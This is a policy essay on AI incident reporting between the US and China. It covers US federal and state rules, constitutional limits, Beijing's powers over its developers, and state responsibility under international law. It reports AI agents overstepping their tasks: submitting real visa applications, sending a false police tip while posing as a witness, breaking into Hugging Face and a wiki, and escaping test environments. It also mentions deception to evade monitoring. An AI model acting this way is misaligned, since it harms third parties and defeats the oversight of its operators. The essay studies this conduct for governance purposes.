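Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

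On 9 October the Force nevertheless told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and its leaders added that this was "not optional". They cited the accord as one reason but did not name a penalty or explain how they would enforce the demand, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over developers.

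Six days later the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should deal with the technology. It put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. According to Emergent, Michael was still working on the reporting procedures with the companies in mid-November.

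The October demand is therefore best read as a warning from officials who have other ways to make trouble for a company. Michael has already mentioned export controls. Ferguson has a more suitable tool in Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency order companies to answer written questions. The FTC has used this power on AI companies before, including OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Such an order helps officials find out what happened months ago, but it is too slow for an emergency.

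By November the Force was offering rewards as well. It urged federal agencies to limit liability, for at least 12 months, for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent, which relies on an unnamed official. The idea makes sense because, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a candid report sets out what failed and when the company knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to find. But federal agencies can promise only their own restraint, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still use the report.

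### State laws

Fischer and Presta write that, as of 30 November, no federal law clearly required companies to report when a model breaks out of its test environment. State laws impose the clearest legal duties. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027 and allow 72 hours.

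These deadlines would often be fast enough to be useful, but the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In California, a model's escape from its developer's control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard. California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, which may forward them to Washington but need not.

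European law has the same weakness. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office when its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But the Act arguably did not cover the incident, because nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed.

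*The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people as long as Congress does not act. That position is reasonable for domestic safety. State laws also impose the only reporting duties that American developers clearly have, but a promise to Beijing that depended on those laws would be unreliable. A state can amend its law without asking the president, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

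### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, would give the federal government firmer powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Promise to Beijing it would best support |
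|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | To stop a model that officials consider dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | To test every frontier model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | To warn of incidents promptly, and perhaps to slow development |

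The MONITOR Act seems well suited to Treasury Secretary Bessent's hope of exchanging testing practices with China. But a rule that applies at release would have missed most of the best-known incidents of 2026, which happened while companies were still testing models or using them internally. Evaluators who work inside a company are more likely to notice such an incident, or at least to hear about it informally.

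The SAFE AI Act is also the slowest of the three. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. It has one Republican backer. In talks with Beijing, American negotiators should not assume that any of these powers will exist.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress cannot give the government unlimited power over developers, because the Constitution protects companies as well as people. Three protections matter here.

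The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak. Courts usually accept a duty to report plain facts, such as a chemical spill, but are more suspicious when a government demands opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies explain how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A developer would have little chance of defeating a rule that it report what its model did on 18 July. It could make a better case against having to publish its views on whether the model might cause a catastrophe. It could not invoke the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals.

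The government also has to be careful about passing on a company's secrets. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's data confidential and then reveals it. An implementing law would therefore have to allow officials to share incident reports with Beijing, and should limit what they share. For example, a message that a model has accidentally entered a Chinese network need not include details of how the model works.

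The Fourth Amendment protects businesses against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm could turn away a safety inspector who had no warrant. Inspectors can get a warrant fairly easily by showing that the visit follows a neutral inspection plan. Some industries have to accept inspections without one, but the Court said in 2015 that it had recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. AI development does not resemble these closely enough for Congress to rely on the exception. Warrants would be a manageable burden for routine inspections, but a more serious one if an accord promised Chinese inspectors access at short notice.

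Limits on publishing code raise the hardest legal problem. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing could take place. Another appeals court agreed in 2001 that code is speech but held that the government may restrict it because of what it does when someone runs it.

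Model weights fit that second ruling better than the first. Researchers publish source code partly so that others can read it, but nobody can learn an idea by reading a model's billions of weights. Congress could probably justify a narrow ban on releasing the weights of a model shown to be able to help make a nerve agent. A general licensing system for open-weight models would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Such bans can also fail in practice. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later after similar material had appeared elsewhere.

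### The visa forms and the false police tip

Two incidents at Anthropic led to the October demand. In one, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When it failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems.

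In the other case, a model posed as someone with knowledge of an unsolved homicide and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip went to a spam folder, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says these and other cases had minimal real-world impact.

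The dates below come from Wilson, Hoefer, Curi and colleagues, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

| | Visa forms | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Model acted | One form in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Anthropic noticed | Late September | Late September |
| Anthropic told the agency concerned | 8 October | 7 October |
| From action to notice | About five months for the first form, five to ten weeks for the others | 81 days |

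Philadelphia police criticised the delay, but most of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened. The company took about ten weeks to notice the tip and then one or two weeks to tell the police. If the Force's demand for immediate disclosure had been in place in July and Anthropic had fully complied, the police would have heard perhaps ten days sooner.

On 16 October, a week after the demand, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers detection as well as reporting. It recommends ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, setting up a way for outsiders to report problems, and notifying the government.

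The guidance also defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to, and those actions compromise the limits that its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. If a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats those actions as instructed, so the agent's own behaviour is not the main cause. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

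Hoefer thinks the visa forms look a lot like a control incident. The police tip seems to qualify for the same reason, since nobody had asked the model to contact a real police force. It is unclear whether either counts as "significant", because a company could argue that 20 unprocessed forms and one message in a spam folder were trivial. The guidance leaves the scoring of severity to future work.

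For American developers, the broad definition is therefore voluntary, while the narrow one is binding in California. Both Anthropic cases probably meet only the broad definition.

### From a laboratory to Beijing

Neither case concerned China. But suppose that on 18 July the model had entered the patient records of a hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's technicians trace the intrusion to an American address and call the security services, who have good reason to suspect American intelligence. The incident channel is meant for this kind of misreading, but the American warning could stop at any of six points on its way to Beijing.

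1. **Nobody at the company notices.** Anthropic found one break-in from January 2026 only in August, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and staff came across the relevant files while preparing material for outside reviewers. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A legal deadline that starts at discovery does nothing about this stage.

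2. **The company decides that the incident is minor, or wants to know more first.** OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the breach of its health statistics service, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation. In the Shanghai case, engineers might need days to establish whether the model had opened any records.

3. **The company's lawyers object.** An early report may be wrong, and a correct one may help the hospital sue. Members of Congress have had trouble getting answers too. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar repeated a question about whether anyone had seen unusual activity in Anthropic's test environments before 23 July, because the company's first reply had not addressed it.

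4. **The report reaches the wrong desk.** OpenAI sent its warning to an Australian government inbox for general enquiries. Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October and the Force a day later. Michael's reporting system should fix this once it works, provided that someone reads the reports at night and at weekends.

5. **The report stays inside the US government.** Michael works at the Pentagon and the Force's chairman runs the intelligence agencies, while Bessent at the Treasury leads the talks with Beijing. Neither government has disclosed who staffs the incident channel, and no published rule obliges Michael's office to pass anything to it. Intelligence officials would also want to make sure that the intrusion was not one of their own operations before anyone denied it.

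6. **Officials choose not to tell Beijing.** They might fear revealing a weakness in an American model, or doubt that a hospital's records amount to an "SI incident". The September texts leave them free to decide this for themselves.

A US Air Force report in 1971 could also have failed at some of these points, since officers can overlook a fault or hesitate to report bad news. But the report did not have to go through a company's legal department, and the officers knew where to send it.

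If the Shanghai case had followed the timetable of the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic would have sent a warning on 7 October, by which time the Chinese security services would have had 81 days to reach their own conclusions. An implementing law could remove the third and fourth obstacles by protecting companies that report and naming one office to receive the reports. It could shorten the delay caused by the second by setting a deadline for preliminary findings. Reducing the first would require the law to mandate continuous monitoring, which costs money and needs inspectors who can tell whether the monitoring works. The last two depend on the president, who could deal with the fifth immediately by ordering the Pentagon to forward serious reports to whoever runs the channel.

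Anthropic could also write to the hospital, as it wrote to the Philadelphia police. The federal guidance lists coordination with affected parties just before notice to the government, and a company that followed it might reach Shanghai well before any diplomat did. But the Chinese security services would then have only a private company's word that no American agency was behind the intrusion.

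## How Beijing could make its developers comply

If a Chinese company's model broke into an American hospital, many US officials would doubt that the company was really private, because people in Washington often assume that Chinese companies are arms of the state. If they are right, the contrast with nuclear arsenals applies only to the United States, and Beijing can make promises about AI as easily as Moscow made them about warheads. American agencies do not always go that far. In September 2026, three of them accused Chinese developers of distilling American models and wrote that this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness", which does not imply that the government ordered it (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation "groundless".

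### Who owns the Chinese developers

A ministry ran China's nuclear weapons programme, as in the Soviet Union, but China's leading AI models come from companies with private founders and shareholders, some of them foreign. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). *China* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy AKE Group, describes Moonshot AI as a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba and others.

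| Developer | Best-known models | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4, R1 | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund; reportedly also Tencent and CATL |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Foreign investment funds, its founder and its employees |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Its founders and private investors, including Alibaba |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Shareholders in Hong Kong, including funds that belong to Chinese cities |
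| MiniMax | MiniMax, Hailuo | Shareholders in Hong Kong; Alibaba and Tencent were early investors |

Z.ai is the clearest case of state investment. It grew out of Tsinghua University and took money from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in 2025. Tencent's largest shareholder, by contrast, is Prosus, a Dutch investment group. State-owned companies such as China Telecom also build models, but not leading ones.

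Private ownership does not protect a company from the Chinese government. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, although the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to unwind its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, as the independent researcher Hogue-Spears recounts in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

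Didi and Manus both acted first and learned afterwards that officials would not allow what they had done. By contrast, the Soviet Ministry of Medium Machine-Building could not have sold itself to an American buyer. Beijing's power over AI companies is therefore more like a very strong regulator's than an owner's, and a regulator has to find out what a company is doing before it can intervene.

### Registration and testing before release

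Beijing's most developed written power is a registration system. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which covers practically every chatbot. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that companies file twice, once with the CAC in Beijing and once with its provincial office. The first filing is largely a formality, but in the second, officials test the model directly over several rounds, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Most of what outsiders know about this testing comes from people who have been through it.

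The system handles many services and can work quickly. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* cites CAC figures of 988 registered services by the end of June 2026, up from 748 six months earlier. Baidu opened its chatbot to the public 16 days after the rules took effect.

For an accord on AI incidents, however, the system has two serious gaps. It does not cover research or tools that a company uses internally, where most of the known American incidents of 2026 began. It also fails to track new versions. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found that the register lists DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one entry and that few developers filed again after updating a model.

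Companies use technical standards to prepare for the tests. One is aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its 2024 predecessor listed 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and unreliable medical answers. The list did not include a model's escape from its test environment. Companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test their models on at least 1,000 drawn from it at random. In a separate test, a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. Such standards are formally voluntary, but a company that ignores them is unlikely to get through registration.

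TC260, the committee behind these standards, deals with more dangerous behaviour in a separate, non-binding framework. The 2025 version covered loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological and nuclear weapons, and recommended circuit breakers that people can operate. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported a third version in September 2026.

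Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could make tests for dangerous abilities a condition of registration without a new legal theory. That would be much easier than passing the American MONITOR Act, which would also require approval before release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no binding duties for developers. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that China's legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft.

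### Control over what leaves the country

In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that they also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. These meetings are known only from anonymous sources.

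A written proposal followed on 16 October. China's commerce and science ministries want to add 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft covers models that a company installs abroad, with simpler licences for open-source technology. It does not cover foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

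Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

Under these draft rules, Beijing, unlike Washington, could have a routine legal opportunity to stop an open-weight model before its release. The rules exempt technology that is already public, so officials could not use them to stop a model after its release.

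### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Chinese reporting deadlines are much shorter than American ones. Since November 2025, most companies that run networks in China have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial office of the CAC, which then has one hour to tell Beijing if the incident is in the two highest grades. Operators of critical infrastructure must make their first report within one hour. California gives frontier developers 15 days in most cases.

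But officials wrote these binding rules with hacked networks and leaked data in mind. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade if, for instance, it exposes the personal data of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An incident in which a model read 300 patient records in Chicago might not qualify, and it is unclear whether harm outside China counts. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidance specifically on classifying and responding to AI incidents, but companies do not have to follow it.

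A separate rule from 2021 limits what companies can tell foreigners. Anyone who finds an unpublished software flaw may report it to the maker of the software, but may not give it to other foreign organisations. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used all over the internet, and told the American non-profit that maintains it, as the rule allowed. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology still suspended the company from a partnership on cyber threats for six months, because it had not promptly told the ministry too. A Chinese AI company would probably consider this case before warning Americans about a problem.

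### Party cells, shares, passports and intelligence work

Beijing also has less formal ways to influence companies, and outsiders disagree most about these.

Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and Party rules call for one wherever at least three Party members work. In state-owned companies, the Party committee has a leading role. In private companies, the Party organisation's formal role is to guide the company and supervise its compliance with law and policy, but this doesn't include a right to command managers. Outsiders can't observe how much influence a Party organisation has in practice at a company such as DeepSeek.

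**State shareholdings** can be tiny and still matter. In 2021 an investment vehicle with links to the CAC bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of three board seats. Company records show the stake, but it is less clear what the director does with the seat. The subsidiary ran news and video apps, which suggests that officials were mainly interested in content.

**Travel limits** have some basis in law, which lets the authorities stop citizens who might endanger national security from leaving China. In 2025 American news outlets reported that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits could prevent leaks, but they also make it harder for the engineers who understand an incident to explain it to Americans in person.

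The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. American officials often cite this as proof that no Chinese company can refuse the security services. Chinese officials reply that the same law protects people's lawful rights and that Beijing does not ask companies to spy abroad. Nobody outside the system knows how often the services make such requests. American law also lets the government secretly demand data from companies, though a court must approve the programme and companies publish rough counts of the requests. The secrecy requirement is a bigger problem for the incident channel than the duty to help, because a Chinese company's denial that it was working for the state proves little if the law would require it to hide such work.

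**Military–civil fusion** is a national strategy for moving technology and people between civilian industry and the armed forces. No single law underpins it, although a 2010 statute lets the state requisition civilian resources during a mobilisation for war. Asia Society describes "rapid response groups" that were set up under China's Central Military Commission in 2018 and are active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. The groups watch for commercial breakthroughs and put the companies in touch with military users. Open records suggest that they kept working through recent purges in the armed forces. The Chinese military may therefore hear of a company's breakthrough before the diplomats do. But looking for useful technology is different from commanding the companies that make it, and the Pentagon also looks for useful products at AI companies.

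### What limits Beijing's control

The government could stop companies from publishing their weights, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, but it has not done so. Open release brings the companies investment, staff and foreign users. MiniMax earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of 2025. Open release also suits companies that are short of chips, because customers run the models on their own machines. An order to stop it would therefore damage some of China's most successful technology companies and much of the goodwill that Beijing gains abroad from free models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable, which Webster sees as a tension that the leadership has not resolved. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight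 Models* suggests that officials may compromise by setting different rules for different levels of risk.

Local governments can also hinder compliance. Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba and has invested in Z.ai, and companies there send their incident reports to the provincial CAC office in the same city. Local officials who report a serious failure could hurt a company whose taxes and prestige they value. China has had a similar problem with disease reporting. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it built a network through which hospitals could alert Beijing directly to infectious diseases. Yet in January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that, as a local official, he had needed authorisation to disclose information about the new coronavirus.

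Companies also resist central agencies, a sign that they are not really arms of the state. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, is supposed to open up the data that large technology companies keep to themselves. Asia Society reports that companies resisted the agency's early attempts just to list what data they hold.

Companies that rely on foreign chips can also object to orders that would use up much of their computing time. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, with encouragement from officials, but failed and went back to Nvidia's. A government that wants its developers to catch up with OpenAI on scarce chips will be reluctant to make them use weeks of computing time on safety tests. Some Chinese companies also use data centres abroad. Chinese inspectors could not enter a data centre in Malaysia without permission, although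 they could put pressure on the company's managers at home.

The history of the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is another limit. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) says that China's early AI rules were meant to protect its controls on online information. The head of the CAC is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Officials with this background know how to test whether a chatbot discusses Tiananmen Square, but testing whether an agent can break out of a laboratory's network takes different skills. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is a network of research bodies that does not itself test models, according to Asia Society.

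The regulators' concerns are broadening, though. Sheehan notes that they have used the same tools to regulate companion chatbots and, more recently, agents. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had drawn attention to loss of control and the biological dangers of AI.

### From Hangzhou to Washington

Suppose that an AI agent being tested at a private laboratory in Hangzhou breaks into the records of a hospital in Chicago. The hospital traces the intrusion to a Chinese address and calls the FBI. The FBI has good reason to suspect a state operation, because US agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden in the networks of American infrastructure companies. The table shows how a warning from the laboratory would reach the White House.

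| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | What could stop the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the intrusion | The laboratory's engineers | None | Nobody is monitoring an internal test |
| Reporting to the province | The company's managers | Four hours, if the rules apply | The harm is abroad or looks small; a report could endanger the next registration |
| Reporting to Beijing | The provincial CAC office | One hour, for the top two grades | Officials protect a local company |
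| Establishing what happened | The CAC, the police and the security services | None published | Agencies disagree, or fear that the intrusion was one of their own |
| Telling Washington | Senior leaders, then whoever staffs the channel | None published | Leaders see an admission as a weakness |

On paper, news of a grave incident could reach the CAC in Beijing about five hours after the company recognised it. Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office, also holds a post on the Party commission above the CAC, and Asia Society expects warnings from the CAC to move quickly towards the top leadership.

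In China, a warning would more likely be delayed after it leaves the company, whereas in the American system it is most likely to be held up before then. He Lifeng's trade officials lead the talks with Washington but cannot order the security services to explain an intrusion, and the Foreign Ministry has even less influence over those services. An official who warned the Americans without permission would take a serious personal risk, so the message would probably wait for approval from China's top leaders.

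The laboratory could try to contact the Americans itself, as Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police. It may tell the hospital that one of its agents got in. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign law enforcement agencies any data stored in China without official approval, so the laboratory would need approval to send the FBI the logs that would prove its story. Without them, the FBI would have only the laboratory's word, which the intelligence law makes hard to believe.

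### Whose orders work, and who can see the result

The events of 2026 only partly support a common view of how the two countries differ. In this view, Beijing can order its companies to do almost anything, though outsiders see little of the result, while Washington can order less but much of what happens becomes public.

US developers complied with Washington more than its laws would suggest. Anthropic kept Fable offline for 18 days after the June export order, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for about two weeks at the government's request. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". Beijing did less than its powers allow. Its October draft rules did not restrict online access to Chinese models, although officials had discussed doing so in July. The companies may have persuaded officials to drop the idea, or the earlier reports may have exaggerated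 the plan.

Outsiders can study a Chinese open-weight model more closely than a closed American one. In July 2026 American and British government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They did not need Moonshot's permission because the model's weights were open. Nobody in Beijing can examine Claude Mythos, a closed model, in the same way. American testing is also becoming less public. The White House's new benchmark for cyber abilities is classified, and in June officials reportedly told the government's main testing centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

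The usual contrast does hold up well for incidents. The public knows about the visa forms and the Australian break-in because American companies or their victims disclosed them. The best-known incidents of 2026 all involved American models. That may be because Chinese models are less capable of such escapes or because Chinese companies keep theirs quiet, and outsiders have no good way to tell which. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI, and that Beijing's appeals for cooperation would be more credible if it passed a law at least as strong as California's.

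Beijing is better placed than Washington to promise to delay the release of a dangerous model, and the United States could check part of that promise by watching what appears online. Beijing would find it harder to make a convincing promise to report accidents, because a year without warnings could mean either that there were no accidents or that they went unreported.

### How Chinese and American experts see the problem

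Some Americans conclude from this that talks have little value. McGuire predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks alongside maximum pressure through export controls. Sheehan also thinks trust is unrealistic but is more hopeful about talks. He argues that a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, even if its promises can't be checked. American negotiators would learn something about the competence of Chinese regulators this way, but not whether a particular company had hidden an accident.

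Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously, but it objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. Asia Society adds that American AI companies cooperate so closely with their government that Beijing suspects they are becoming part of the American national security state. Washington has the same suspicion about Chinese developers, and each government denies it about its own.

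The two sides agree more in their official documents than this suspicion implies. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, before the current American administration took office. Officials who describe a risk in similar words may also still disagree about whether a given event deserves a warning.

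Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, thinks the incident channel can work without trust if both governments accept that they share certain vulnerabilities. He recommends named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures, so that each side can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. His proposal would help with the last stage of the Chicago case, where a Chinese official needs to know whom to call and what to report. It would not help a provincial office that never heard from the laboratory. Lim and Kok also point out that the private sector is still missing from the plan.

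## Who answers when a private developer causes the breach

A developer that hides an accident could put its government in breach of a risk-reduction agreement without any official knowing. Whether it does depends on when international law treats a company's conduct as the state's, and on exactly what the government promised.

Companies sometimes stay silent about incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, but only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). A developer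 could hide a similar incident from its own government as well, and the site could belong to a foreign ministry.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a group of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly rely on them. As the International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not define those obligations, so a government is responsible for an AI incident only if it breached a treaty or another rule of international law.

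Attribution is the legal rule for when an act counts as the act of a state. A private company's conduct normally doesn't count as a state's, according to the International Law Commission's commentary (2007). Four exceptions could matter for AI.

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, even when officials disobey orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from a French citizen, then took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as officers. By the same reasoning, if a Soviet crew had disobeyed orders and launched a missile, the launch would have been an act of the Soviet Union. A private AI developer is not a state organ, so this rule does not make the state responsible when the developer disobeys its government.

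A state also answers for companies that exercise public powers under its law, such as a firm that runs a prison. Training and selling AI models is not a public power. The rule could apply if a government hired a developer to decide visa applications and the developer's agent went wrong while deciding them.

A company's conduct also counts as the state's if the company carries it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. But the Court did not hold Washington responsible for all their abuses, because there was no proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to an armed group, although it was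 deciding a different legal question. Neither test covers a developer that hides an incident from its government, because a government cannot direct conduct it does not know about.

The requirement of control also means that Beijing is not responsible for Chinese developers' actions merely because it has so much power over them. The Commission treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises public powers or the state used its ownership to bring about the particular result. If a Z.ai agent broke into an American hospital's network, Hangzhou's investment in the company would therefore not make China responsible, but an order from a Chinese security service to carry out the break-in would.

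The remaining exception applies when a state later adopts a private act as its own. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack on the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act after Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to continue it. A government that learns late of a developer's break-in would adopt it by, for example, defending it and keeping the stolen data for its own use, but not by merely saying nothing.

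### Due diligence

None of these exceptions makes a government responsible for an incident that a developer hid from it. But the government may be responsible for its own carelessness under the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent private actors on its territory from harming other states.

The classic case involved a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes drifted across the border and damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, although a private company ran the smelter, and ordered controls on the smelter's emissions. The case was easier than most because Canada had already agreed to arbitrate and to pay for earlier damage.

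*Corfu Channel* (1949) is closer to the problem of hidden incidents because it concerned a failure to warn. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, reasoning that Albania kept a close watch on the strait and so must have known about the mines. But the Court refused to assume that Albania knew simply because the mines were in its waters.

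A government whose developer has deceived it is in a better position than Albania was, but its defence would still fail if it had made no serious attempt to find out what its developers were doing. In 2011 an international tribunal concluded that a government sponsoring a private company to mine the deep seabed cannot rely on a contract alone and must also have suitable laws and enforce them. It added that riskier activities demand more care and that the standard can rise as knowledge improves. If the same approach applied to AI, Washington could have excused an unexpected escape more easily in January 2026 than it could now, after a year of break-ins.

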